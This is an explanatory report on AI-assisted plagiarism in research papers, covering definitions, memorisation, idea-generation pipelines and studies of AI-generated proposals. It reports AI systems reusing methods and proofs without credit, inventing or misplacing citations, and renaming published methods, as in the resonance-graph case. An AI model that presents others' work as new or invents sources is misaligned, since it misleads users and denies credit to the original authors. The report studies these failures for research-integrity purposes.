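# AI-assisted plagiarism in academic papers: how reworded work is produced, detected and rejected

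## What counts as plagiarism when the words are new

Plagiarism in research is the use of another person's words, ideas or results without credit. Language models, the AI programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, have made it very easy to plagiarize by restating an existing paper's method or argument in new words without citing it. An author may ask for this deliberately, or may only want help with a draft and receive a paragraph that closely follows a paper the author has never read. The checking software that publishers and universities have long used looks for strings of shared words, so it often misses both kinds of copying.

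A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Training produces a large set of numerical settings, with no record of which document shaped which setting. If the model searches the web or reads a file that its user supplies, there is at least a document to cite. Lemley and Ouellette argue in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* that these systems rarely copy anyone's creative expression but are bad at identifying where their ideas come from. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik take a similar view in a commentary summarised in Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026). They say that easy rephrasing makes word-for-word copying less of an issue, but that taking ideas remains a serious one.

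*Uncredited reuse* is a neutral term for taking text, a method or an idea from earlier work without citing it, whether or not the author meant to. The *suspect paper* is the paper under examination, and the *source paper* is the earlier work it may draw on.

### One method, reused four ways

Suppose a published paper on image recognition describes a way of cleaning up training data:

> We train two copies of the network on different halves of the data. We then delete every image on which the two copies disagree and train a third network on the images that remain.

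*Verbatim plagiarism* is copying sentences word for word from one paper into another without quotation marks or a citation. Text matching, which searches for word strings that a paper shares with stored documents, finds this easily if the source paper is among those documents.

*Paraphrase plagiarism* keeps the content of the passage and changes the wording:

> Our pipeline fits a pair of models to disjoint subsets of the corpus. It drops any example with conflicting predictions, and a fresh model learns from the rest.

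The two passages have only the words *a*, *of*, *the* and *and* in common, yet they correspond step by step. In *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, Lee, Le and colleagues (2022) count three techniques as paraphrase: swapping in synonyms, reordering words, and translating a passage into another language and back. They studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and one of their examples shows how rewording can remove credit to sources. After they trained a version of the model further on COVID-19 research, it wrote that cardiovascular disease, diabetes and hypertension increased the risk of severe illness. The matching training passage made nearly the same claims, more cautiously, and included five reference numbers that were missing from the model's sentence.

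*Idea plagiarism* is taking a method, an argument or a finding, even when no passages match. A paper on speech recognition might train two recognisers on separate recordings, discard the clips that they transcribe differently, give the procedure a new name and describe it in three pages of equations. A reader who knew the image paper would recognise the method, but comparing the two papers sentence by sentence would not reveal it. Lee and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for core content that has been expanded or condensed, because their program needs two passages to compare. Their results on idea plagiarism therefore don't apply to a case like the speech paper.

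In *duplicate submission*, authors reuse their own work rather than someone else's. The image-recognition team sends its paper to two conferences at once, or publishes it and then resubmits it under a new title, with the method reworded and no mention of the first version. Nobody loses credit, but two sets of reviewers do the same work and readers may count one result as two. *Penalties for Publication Violations*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, lists republishing one's own work as a separate violation from plagiarism. Such reuse can be legitimate, however. The *Ethical Requirements* of IEEE, a large engineering society and publisher, allow a journal article to grow out of a conference paper if the article adds substantial technical material, cites the earlier version and explains how the two differ.

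### What needs a citation and what doesn't

IEEE's definition of plagiarism covers prior ideas, processes, results and algorithms as well as text, so the speech paper meets it just as a copied paragraph would. The source doesn't have to be a formal publication. ACM's policy, quoted in *Redefining plagiarism in the age of AI* from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, extends to preprints, tutorials and other unpublished material. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, gives the example of a scientist named Gilchrist, who was working on a theory of how people perceive lightness. He felt obliged to credit a local plumber who had given him a useful insight in casual conversation.

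Common knowledge, such as the fact that wrongly labelled images harm training, needs no citation. Neither does standard phrasing, such as "we split the data into training, validation and test sets", versions of which appear in many papers. The US federal definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Plagiarism* section, exempts limited use of near-identical phrases that describe a commonly used methodology. The exemption does not cover distinctive methods, which still need a citation even when the sentence describing them is routine.

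Researchers who independently arrive at a published finding have not plagiarized it, though they may need to correct their paper. The Office of Research Integrity describes a team that reported that people can have visual sensations of motion when they wave a hand in front of their covered eyes. The team was apparently unaware that others had published on the effect since 1970, in one case with a similar experiment and similar results. A later correction cited the earlier work.

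From the outside, that episode is hard to tell apart from *cryptomnesia*, in which a person remembers an idea, forgets where it came from and takes it for their own. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case involving AI. A model's training text includes an obscure paper from 1975, and its output tracks that paper's argument, but the user has never heard of the paper. They concede that the model might have produced the same argument if nobody had written the 1975 paper. The better known a source is within its field, the more plausible it is that the source contributed to the output.

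The line between common background and one person's contribution was blurry well before AI-assisted plagiarism. In *Plagiarism in the age of AI*, Paulson (2026), a Cambridge computer scientist who works on machine-checked proof, recalls conference papers he read around 2015. Many opened with the same three items: the Pentium processor's division bug, the crash of the Ariane 5 rocket, and Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never prove there are none. The bug and the crash were about twenty years old by then. Paulson grants that they set off a surge of work on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as intended, but he finds their true relevance unclear. He came to think that many of his complaints about badly written papers were really complaints about plagiarism.

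This case is awkward because none of the three facts needs a citation, and it would be hard to say who first put them together. Still, authors who open this way have probably taken the motivation for their work from other people's introductions. Paulson calls plagiarism a tricky concept to pin down. A language model makes the habit effortless because it is likely to produce the opening that most papers in a field share.

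### Whether intent matters

Definitions differ on whether a person can plagiarise by accident. The American Association of University Professors' 1989 definition, quoted in the Office of Research Integrity's *Avoiding plagiarism, self-plagiarism, and other questionable writing practices*, required an intention to pass the material off as one's own. ACM's policy refers to "intentionally paraphrasing". IEEE's definition does not mention state of mind. The Council of Science Editors' *3.1 Description of Research Misconduct* cites a 1999 consensus definition of misconduct that covers behaviour "intentional or not".

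Much of this disagreement probably arises because the definitions are used for different purposes. A university has to establish blame before it dismisses someone, but an editor can decide that a paper lacks a citation without doing so. US federal rules define plagiarism without requiring intent, but another part of the Code of Federal Regulations allows a finding of misconduct only if the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly and departed significantly from accepted practice. Roig (2017) therefore warns in *A guide to ethical writing* that subtle plagiarism can be unethical even if a federal agency would not count it as misconduct.

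"Recklessly" is the word that matters most for AI-assisted writing. The current rule, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), has applied in full since January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*, it defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The definition doesn't settle whether a researcher who pastes in a model's method section without searching the literature is reckless, though the case that they are gets stronger as warnings about the risk multiply. To remove this ambiguity, Hosseini and Resnik would revise definitions of misconduct to state that a person can commit it while using an AI tool. The organisers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, already hold authors responsible for any plagiarism that a model introduces into their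 paper.

Earp and colleagues offer a reason to care about the innocent cases too. They distinguish the wrong of receiving unearned credit from the wrong of denying someone else credit they earned. An author who discloses the use of AI addresses only the first. Missing attribution also harms readers. If someone found an error in the 1975 paper and someone else repaired it, a reader who doesn't know that the argument comes from that paper has no way to find either.

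### AI-written, unoriginal and uncredited

Whether a model wrote the text, whether the work is new, and whether it takes from a source without credit are separate questions, though people often confuse them when arguing about AI and plagiarism. A paper can have model-written text, unoriginal work or uncredited borrowing without the other two, and these may not all be problems.

A researcher might devise a new way of filtering data, run the experiments, cite the relevant papers and have a language model draft the prose. The text is then AI-written, but the work is original and every source is credited. ICLR's 2026 policy permits this as long as the authors disclose their use of the model.

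The study of covered eyes was unoriginal, but it does not appear to be plagiarized. People wrote it, and as far as anyone knows they took nothing from the earlier reports.

Suppose a hospital team writes every word of its paper itself and reports a new finding about chest X-rays. The team cleaned its data with the two-network method from the image-recognition paper, which it had read but does not cite. Although the finding is new and the team wrote the text, it reused the method without credit.

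Each of these papers would need a different check. An *AI-text detector* estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, without searching for a source. A *novelty check*, an automated search for earlier work with the same idea, might well flag the covered-eyes study. Neither is designed to catch the hospital team. Doing so requires comparing the team's paper with the image paper and checking the reference list.

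The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems proposes widening the definition of plagiarism to cover the unacknowledged work of "another human or machine", because science depends on knowing who contributed what. Under that rule, an author who passes off a model's prose as their own commits plagiarism even if the prose draws on no particular paper. The proposal is workable, but it gives credit to the model and not to researchers whose papers were used without citation.

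### Searching for a source

Anyone who suspects uncredited reuse has to find the source paper among millions of candidates. A literature search ranks stored papers by how well they match a query, which can be a few keywords or an entire passage. The older approach compares words. BM25, a standard formula for this, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Lee and colleagues used it to find the ten training documents most similar to each text GPT-2 wrote, and then compared passages within those ten. BM25 would have little basis for matching the reworded filtering passage above to its source, because the words they share (*a*, *of*, *the* and *and*) appear in nearly every English document.

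The newer approach compares the approximate meanings of texts. A trained model turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often several hundred, computed so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Treating the numbers as coordinates lets us measure the distance between two texts. The original filtering passage and its paraphrase would probably be close together, but so would many honest papers about mislabelled data, because closeness reflects a shared topic at least as much as borrowing.

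### From upload to publication

Computer science conferences publish much of the field's important research, and a typical submission goes through the same few stages. The authors first upload an anonymous copy of the paper by a fixed deadline, along with their names, which the system hides from reviewers. ICLR also asks them to state how they used language models. Only the authors can notice reused work at this stage, and if a model drafted the method section, they may not realize it contains any.

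The program chairs, who run the selection, then check for papers that break rules such as those on length or anonymity. They can reject such a paper without a full review, which is called a *desk rejection*. They can also run text-matching software and compare submissions with each other. Because they can see the authors' names, they are better able than reviewers to spot a duplicate submission.

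Next, several reviewers read each paper without knowing who wrote it, under an *area chair*, a senior reviewer who oversees a group of submissions and recommends decisions. This is the best chance of catching idea plagiarism, because a specialist may recognise a method under any wording, but the paper has to happen to reach someone who knows the source. Because the paper is anonymous, a reviewer who notices that it closely resembles an earlier one can't tell whether the same people wrote both. Someone who can see the names has to decide whether it is plagiarism or duplication. Reviewers can also plagiarise the papers they review. The Office of Research Integrity counts the unauthorised use of ideas or unique methods from a manuscript under review as misappropriation.

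In Paulson's department, students answer questions about their programming assignments in a short interview, because the department assumes that someone who didn't write the code won't know anything about it. Conferences lack this check. Authors can often respond to reviewers, but they do so in writing, with days to prepare, and can use a language model to help.

The area chair weighs the reviews and makes a recommendation, and the program chairs make the final decision. Some publishers check accepted papers again before publication, and IEEE does this for everything that enters its digital library. The source paper's authors, who are the people most likely to recognise the work, usually first see it when it is published. They may see it sooner at a conference like ICLR, which posts anonymous submissions publicly during review. According to ACM's *Submitting and Investigating Claims*, ACM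 handles complaints about both published papers and those still under consideration. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* counts 82 new claims for fiscal year 2025, of which 66 concerned conference publications. Authorship violations, which include plagiarism and other offences, accounted for 62 of the claims.

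## How a language model restates existing work without naming it

Published work gets into a new paper without credit in four main ways. A language model can recall it from training, an automated idea generator can draw on its abstract, a person can ask a model to reword it, and a person or program can blend it with other papers. The citation is lost at a different point in each case, so a different person or program could have supplied it.

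### Recall from training data

Suppose a researcher asks a model how to clean up a set of wrongly labelled images, and it suggests a two-network method from an image-recognition paper without naming the paper. The researcher typed only a question, and the model drew the method from its training, which left it with no reliable link to the source. If the method is famous, the model will probably name it correctly too, because the method and its name appear together in thousands of papers. It is less likely to name the source of a method from an obscure paper, which few other papers mention.

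Researchers call this retention *memorisation*. Most of their work concerns exact copying, which they can easily test by showing a model the start of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest word for word. *ParaPO* (2025) summarises earlier findings that larger models copy more, and that models are more likely to copy passages repeated in the training text. *Obliviate* (2025) distinguishes exact copying from *semantic memorisation*, in which a model absorbs the concepts in a text, and describes semantic memorisation as generally desirable. A model must absorb concepts to be useful for research, but those concepts include methods, and a model can describe a method without repeating a sentence of the paper it came from.

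The Penn State study of GPT-2 was an early attempt to measure reuse beyond exact copying. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-2 because a close copy of its training text was public. They took 10,000 texts from each of twelve combinations of model size and sampling method, which is the rule for picking each next word from the model's probabilities. Larger models mostly reused more text. Sampling methods that excluded unlikely words also increased reuse, perhaps because they push the model towards continuations it has memorised.

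Researchers further trained small copies of GPT-2 on specialised text. Under one sampling rule, the model trained on COVID-19 papers paraphrased them in 5.5% of its outputs, condensed or expanded their content in 4.9%, and copied them word for word in 0.5%. A model trained on research abstracts from many fields paraphrased its training text in 5 of 30,000 outputs. The COVID-19 papers resembled one another far more than the abstracts did. When the researchers removed the most similar papers and trained the model again, paraphrasing fell from 6.0% to 4.1%. Much of the reworded material therefore seems to come from points that many papers repeat, which are also the points least likely to need a citation.

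These numbers are rough. The group's program found fewer than half of the known cases of idea plagiarism in its test data, and a check by hand confirmed only 62% of the passages it labelled as idea plagiarism. Lee and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, which is reasonable for exact copying but less so for ideas. GPT-2 is also much smaller than current models, so the rates may not apply to them.

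*Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) later tightened the definition. It counts an output as idea memorisation only if it contains information from the part of a training passage that wasn't in the prompt, which rules out summaries of the prompt.

Developers of the major commercial models keep their training text private, so outsiders can't repeat the GPT-2 study on those models and researchers use open ones instead. *Hubble* (2025) describes models whose developers planted passages in the training text. Given two paraphrases of a sentence, the models began to favour the planted one after as few as four repetitions. This shows memory for wording rather than ideas. *FictionalQA* (2025) is more relevant because it found that models very often learn facts and styles without memorising word for word any document that contains them.

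Suppressing exact copying in a language model may turn some of it into paraphrase, which is harder to notice. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes adjusting an open model, Pythia-2.8B, to reproduce fewer training passages. A weak adjustment reduced exact copying, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the training text without being exact copies rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. The paper measured closeness with embeddings, so some of these outputs may only share a topic with the training text.

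When a language model restates existing work, readers may find almost no copied wording. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) describes a version of GPT-3 trained further on philosophical works. Its answers shared no word strings with those works except some stock phrases of analytic philosophy. The paper leaves open whether this counts as plagiarism, since the answers still used other authors' ideas without acknowledgement.

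### Idea-generation pipelines

A pipeline is a program that calls a language model in a fixed series of steps. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, built one that takes a research topic, such as reducing factual errors in language models, and returns a ranked list of project proposals. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and works as follows:

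1. The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, until it has collected up to 120 papers. It scores them on relevance, on whether they report experiments and on whether they could inspire new projects.
2. The model writes 4,000 short "seed" ideas. For half of them, its prompt includes the titles and abstracts of ten papers picked at random from the 20 with the highest scores.
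3. The program compares the ideas' embeddings and drops any idea too similar to an earlier one. About 200 ideas, or 5%, survive.
4. The model expands each survivor into a full proposal with a problem, a motivation, a method, an experiment plan, worked examples and a fallback plan.
5. The model compares proposals in pairs over five rounds. As in a chess tournament, each proposal meets others with similar scores.

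The prompt includes real methods under their real titles, but the proposal template has no field for references or related work. If the abstract of the image-recognition paper is among the ten in the prompt and the model proposes the same filtering method, the finished proposal has no obvious place to name the paper. Removing duplicates doesn't help, because that step compares the ideas only with each other. A final filter compares proposals with published papers, but it discards only about 1% of the proposals.

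The tournament may favour borrowed work. Si and colleagues chose their ranking method by testing whether a model could tell accepted ICLR papers from rejected ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. A proposal that restates a strong published paper would presumably rank well too.

When a model restates work it recalls from training, nobody has a list of likely sources. A pipeline that puts ten abstracts in the prompt could easily provide one by attaching those abstracts to each proposal. The list wouldn't show which paper the model had used, if any, but it would give the user ten papers to read before claiming the idea. If a seed idea was written without abstracts, the user would still have to search the literature.

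In a study by Si and colleagues, 79 researchers reviewed proposals without knowing which came from people, and rated the AI proposals as more novel. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told experts to look for sources, and the experts judged about a quarter of a set of AI-generated documents plagiarised. Most of the full set came from a cheaper run of the pipeline Si and colleagues had used. The two results are compatible, since a borrowed method looks new to a reviewer who has never seen the source.

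### Rewording one paper on request

A person can also give a model a whole paper, ask for the same method in new words, and deliberately leave out the citation. A careless author can plagiarize by accident, by pasting in old notes and asking the model to improve the prose, having forgotten that some sentences came from someone else's paper.

Even older models could restate existing work competently. *PlagBench* (Lee, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 on paraphrasing and summarising scientific abstracts, short stories and technology news. About 78% of the paraphrases and 87% of the summaries passed automatic checks of meaning, accuracy and language, although the pass marks were loose. Human annotators agreed unanimously on only 52% of the paraphrase labels, against 75% for summaries. The paper suggests that people differ on how much a text can be reworded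 before its meaning changes. Reviewers deciding whether one paper restates another are likely to differ in the same way.

Some models refuse requests to disguise existing work, but a plagiarist can switch to one that complies. Gupta and Pruthi needed disguised versions of 480 papers to test detection software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to write them, so they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the same period. A model may also fail to recognise plagiarism when the user asks only for clearer prose, as honest authors routinely do.

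### Merging several papers

A merged paper might take its data filtering from the image-recognition paper, its training procedure from a second paper and its experiments from a third. The sources may be supplied to the model as full papers or abstracts, or come from its training data. The resulting method matches none of them as a whole, so an author can easily conclude that none of them is the source. Gupta and Pruthi account for such mixing in their five-point scale, on which a proposal scores 5 if its method maps step by step onto one or two earlier papers, and 4 if a significant portion mixes two or three.

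Merging can also be deliberate. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) imagines an AI agent told to survey a major conference's latest proceedings and combine the results into a new submission. Mossel considers this practical today. The organisers of PAN, a plagiarism-detection competition, built synthetic merged papers for their 2026 task.

Researchers have always combined existing methods. One of Si and colleagues' reviewers, commenting on a proposal by a human researcher, said that both of its parts were well studied but that joining them would be "reasonably novel" if nobody had done so. That seems right, so a merged paper is plagiarism because it omits the sources of its parts, not because it combines them.

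*Long runs of integers with small prime factors and the divisor function* (2026), a number theory paper, states that most of its argument follows Erdős, Graham, Ivić and Pomerance, and lists the steps it adapts from them. Its author gave Claude Fable 5.1 their theorem and proof, together with part of an AI-generated preprint, and the model returned a stronger result. The author checked and rewrote the proof. The author also ran the model again without the preprint, and it reached a weaker bound of the same order by a different argument, which suggests that the preprint wasn't essential. Few authors test their sources this way, but anyone who records what they gave the model could. The test is much harder when the source is in the training data.

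### Whether misattribution is built in

Mossel uses the term "automated plagiarism" for misattribution that arises from how models generate text and not from anyone's intent. Mossel cites evidence that models can reproduce training passages exactly, and expects them to do the same with ideas and proofs. A model doesn't record which documents its sentences draw on, so it generally can't recover its sources. When asked for references, it often invents them. Even when a model retrieves documents, the link between each claim and its source is imperfect.

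According to Mossel, models usually avoid presenting a derivation as their own discovery. When asked, they report that a search found no earlier result. The user takes this to mean that the result is new and publishes it, so the earlier author loses the credit even though nobody has lied.

Mossel also argues that outsiders can't determine whether a model reasoned its way to a result or retrieved it, so anyone who attributes a discovery to AI should publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself, and all prompts and responses. IBM has released the first three for its Granite models, but the major commercial developers don't release their training data.

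The strongest part of this case is that models have no map back to their sources. The step from copied sentences to copied ideas is weaker, because it is an expectation that the experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia support only loosely. Mossel also concedes that models sometimes attribute their sources correctly, and that the charge of plagiarism doesn't apply when they do. How much this weakens the case depends on how often it happens, especially now that models can search.

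### What happens when models can search

Mathematics provides good evidence because experts can often say exactly which earlier proof a new one follows. Thomas Bloom's website lists more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some are labelled "open" only because nobody noticed that a solution existed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

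In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several other problems on the site, part of a wave of AI solutions to problems listed as open. Problem 397 turned out to have been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts. A community register of AI work on the problems, cited in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), lists 57 results that AI reached without significant human help and for which nobody has found comparable literature. For another 24 such results, about 30% of the total, someone found comparable literature afterwards.

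A model whose solution matches an earlier one may have found it independently. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that many of the problems solved by AI were obscure and yielded to straightforward modifications of well-known techniques, though it names three solutions, including that of the unit distance conjecture, as clear exceptions. A search also can't prove that a result is new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum member with a strong record of finding earlier solutions looked for one to that problem and found none, but that one may still exist.

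First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems whose solutions are unpublished and has experts referee the answers. One problem in the June 2026 round resembled another that the mathematician Richard Schwartz had already solved in print. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) reports that three of the four systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's proof. Two of these never cited his paper, although they reused even its labels T, B, D and H. The third cited it only as background to a different part of the argument.

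The referees asked for only minor revisions to all three solutions because their instructions gave most weight to correctness. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately if a person had submitted it. Referees noted missing citations in 15 of the round's 39 solutions, even though the systems could fetch some papers and several tried to check their references. One solution to another problem cited an earlier paper for the theorem it was supposed to prove, but the paper doesn't contain that theorem.

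First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) scored attribution separately from correctness. By October, leading models cited the literature "substantially better than before" (First Proof, 2026). Even so, referees considered the citations adequate in only 4 of 10 solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model had web search switched on, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). ProofCouncil, a university-built program that coordinates Astra with several other models, had adequate citations in 7 of 10. It cost $1,888 to run, against $36 for Astra alone, but its proofs were also better. Solutions with inadequate citations weren't necessarily plagiarised, because a wrong or unhelpful reference can also make citations inadequate.

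Mossel's claim therefore holds better for a model on its own than for a system built around one. A search can find an earlier paper with the same content, which is usually all the reader and the earlier author need, even though it can't reveal which training document shaped a sentence. ProofCouncil's results suggest that extra work can recover many of the missing citations, but somebody has to decide that the work is worth doing.

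### Mossel's remedies

Mossel proposes four remedies. The simplest is for researchers to search the literature carefully before they present a model's answer as their own result. Researchers can do this now, and the Erdős problems suggest that they should not rely only on the model that produced the answer to do the search. Careful searching would not stop people who copy deliberately.

Another proposal is to limit how much scientific work commercial models are trained on until they attribute it reliably. That would reduce how much they recall from training, but they could still reword a paper that a user pastes in or abstracts that a pipeline retrieves. It could also make models worse at recognising that an idea already exists.

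Mossel also suggests a longer embargo between a paper's deposit and its public release, so that developers can't train on it at once. But reviewers couldn't read the paper during the embargo either, so they would be less likely to recognise a copy, and honest researchers would be more likely to repeat the work without knowing.

The last of the four remedies is to have language models screen papers for plagiarism and misattribution, provided the screening tools are transparent and open to audit. Only this remedy could catch deliberate rewording, but only if the software could find a source that shares few words with the suspect paper.

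## How often AI-generated research has been found to copy

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Gupta and Pruthi presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025. Specialists looked for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents, and the source papers' authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 (24%). Forty of the documents were research proposals and ten were complete papers that an AI system had written as demonstrations, so the 24% is not a rate for papers that researchers publish. The closest measurement for published papers counts passages that resemble earlier work, but passages can resemble each other for innocent reasons.

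### Thirteen experts look for sources

The 13 experts, mostly PhD students or recent graduates, worked in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They named topics they knew well, such as evaluating machine translation or reducing false statements by language models. For each of twelve topics, Gupta and Pruthi generated five proposals with the pipeline that Si and colleagues had built, and an expert chose three to check, for a total of 36 new proposals.

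The developers of two AI systems had published the other 14 documents to show what their systems could do. Four were proposals from Si and colleagues, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that generates a project idea, runs the experiments and writes up the results.

The experts looked for specific papers that each proposal might have copied, concentrating on its method section. They considered only papers that had appeared by April 2024, the training data cutoff for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated the new proposals. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5. Whenever an expert gave a 4 or a 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source paper's authors and adjusted the score according to the reply.

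The table gives the final scores. Its last column counts only the documents whose source authors replied.

| Score | Meaning | All documents | Source authors replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method maps one-to-one onto one or two earlier papers | 9 (18%) | 7 (14%) |
| 4 | A significant portion of the method mixes two or three earlier works | 9 (18%) | 5 (10%) |
| 3 | Decent similarity to existing methods, but no exact match | 16 (32%) | 4 (8%) |
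| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 (28%) | 2 (4%) |
| 1 | Completely novel | 2 (4%) | 0 |

Gupta and Pruthi count scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. Source authors confirmed 12 such cases, which gives the 24%. Adding six cases whose source authors they couldn't reach raises the figure to 36%.

The last column also shows that the experts sometimes overstated the copying. It includes six documents with final scores of 2 or 3, although Gupta and Pruthi wrote to source authors only about documents first scored 4 or 5. The experts must therefore have first flagged 24 documents, nearly half the set. Source authors replied about 18 of these and upheld 12. If the authors who didn't reply had upheld the same proportion, the total would be 16 documents, or 32%, so the 36% is probably a little high.

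The showcase examples did no better than the new proposals. Source authors confirmed plagiarism in two of the four examples from Si and colleagues and three of the ten from The AI Scientist. The other 7 confirmed cases were among the 36 new proposals (19%). These numbers are too small to show that the showcase examples were worse, but the developers clearly hadn't screened out the copies when choosing them. The documents that scored 5 had also passed automated plagiarism checks, and Gupta and Pruthi later tested this kind of software separately.

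### The resonance graph

One of the four showcase proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", addresses the familiar problem that a language model can sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Gupta and Pruthi trace its method to *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun. Both the proposal and the paper suggest asking a model the same question several times and estimating its uncertainty from how much its answers agree.

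Suppose someone asks a model five times when a certain bridge opened, and it answers 1932 four times and 1923 once. We can record the agreement in a grid with a row and a column for each answer, putting a 1 where two answers agree and a 0 where they don't. Longer answers may agree only in part, so the grid can also hold values in between. Mathematicians call this a *weighted adjacency matrix*. The model is answering consistently if most of the values are high, and is uncertain if the answers split into groups that disagree.

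The 2023 paper uses a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of points in a network is linked. The AI-generated proposal uses a "resonance graph", a network in which each answer is a point and answers that support each other more have stronger links. The matrix and the graph contain exactly the same information under different names. Gupta and Pruthi matched the other components of the proposal's method to the paper in the same way. The paper's authors read the proposal and agreed that it was plagiarised.

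The reviewers who rated this proposal for Si and colleagues didn't notice the match. They were judging whether the idea seemed new and workable, and searching for "resonance graph" probably wouldn't have led them to the 2023 paper.

Gupta and Pruthi's suggestion that the model may have learned to disguise existing work goes further than the evidence. The pipeline prompted the model for new methods, and papers that introduce new methods usually give them new names, so a model that imitates such papers will coin names too. The effect on Lin, Trivedi and Sun is the same either way.

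The second case that Gupta and Pruthi describe in detail is less clear-cut. The AI Scientist wrote a paper on diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Its method, DualDiff, combines the outputs of two such models, using learned weights to set how much each contributes. The experts matched it to *Switch Diffusion Transformer* (2024), which has the same weighting mechanism and a very similar term in its training objective. The system did 20 rounds of literature searches for citations but did not cite that paper.

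DualDiff scored 5 for its overlap with *Switch Diffusion Transformer*, whose authors confirmed the match. But Gupta and Pruthi say that the source paper had explored the shared concept in a different context, and they trace another part of DualDiff to a second paper. A person who adapted the mechanism to a new setting and cited both papers would have made an ordinary, modest contribution. The resonance graph proposal, by contrast, would have little left to contribute once it cited its source.

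### How much weight the 24% can bear

The experts were not neutral, because their instructions described the "correct mindset" as suspicion that a proposal was a rephrased version of existing research and told them to find the original "to prove this point". The instructions also stated the study's hypothesis and asked for cases that would score at least 4. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that this could raise scores, and it evidently did, since source authors lowered four of them by two points or more.

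Those cuts are reassuring because they show that source authors didn't simply accept the experts' claims. But source authors have their own bias, because being told that a document may have copied their work gives them some reason to see a likeness. Gupta and Pruthi published the documents and the experts' explanations, so a sceptical reader can compare each pair.

The experts needed some suspicion to find copying, as the failure of the earlier reviewers shows. Gupta and Pruthi call their results a likely lower bound because the experts had limited time and could have missed sources. But the experts and source authors may also have been too ready to see copying, so the true rate could be above or below 24%.

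A bigger weakness is that the experts checked no proposals written by people. Researchers often build on each other's methods, sometimes without adequate credit, and a motivated specialist could presumably find close precedents for some human proposals too. The AI result would look unremarkable if the same search had found plagiarism in 20% of those, but alarming if it had found it in only 2%. Si and colleagues had collected human proposals for their own study, so such a comparison was at least conceivable. Without one, the 24% figure doesn't establish that AI systems plagiarise more than people do.

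The sample was also small, at 50 documents, and it wasn't random. Each expert could choose three proposals out of five and may have preferred those that looked familiar. Even with a random sample of that size, the usual margin of error would put the rate anywhere from about 14% to 37%. The 36 new proposals covered only natural language processing and came from one model. To save money, Gupta and Pruthi also had the pipeline start from fewer short ideas, which left 138 distinct ones per topic, nearly a third fewer than in the original run.

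The experts could establish that a proposal matched an earlier paper, but not that the model had copied from that paper. The model could have arrived at some of the simpler methods by combining common techniques. Anyone who ran the proposed project and published the results would still need to cite the earlier paper.

When Gupta and Pruthi informally asked models for references, the models usually cited a few well-known papers. Asking for references would therefore do little to get an obscure source credited.

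### Later studies with newer systems

The systems in the experiment date from 2024. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) compared five designs to see whether more elaborate systems produce more original work. In one, a model criticises and revises its own drafts. In another, based on Google's Co-Scientist, several AI agents debate a proposal, and one of them has the role of challenging derivative ideas.

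Six experts gave 30 ratings in all. On a scale from 0 to 5, the self-criticism design averaged 2.17 for novelty. The Co-Scientist design and one that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro each averaged 4.17. Saraogi and colleagues take this as evidence that multi-step systems can reduce plagiarism.

The large difference in ratings doesn't establish the conclusion about plagiarism. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't repeat the search for sources or run an automated similarity check. They asked experts how novel the proposals seemed, and experts answering that question had missed the source of the resonance graph. Each design also received only six ratings.

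A much larger study gives a better reason to think that newer models might repeat themselves less. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the research question and background from each of a set of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but withheld the authors' hypotheses. The models proposed hypotheses, and 6,749 scientists rated those derived from their own papers.

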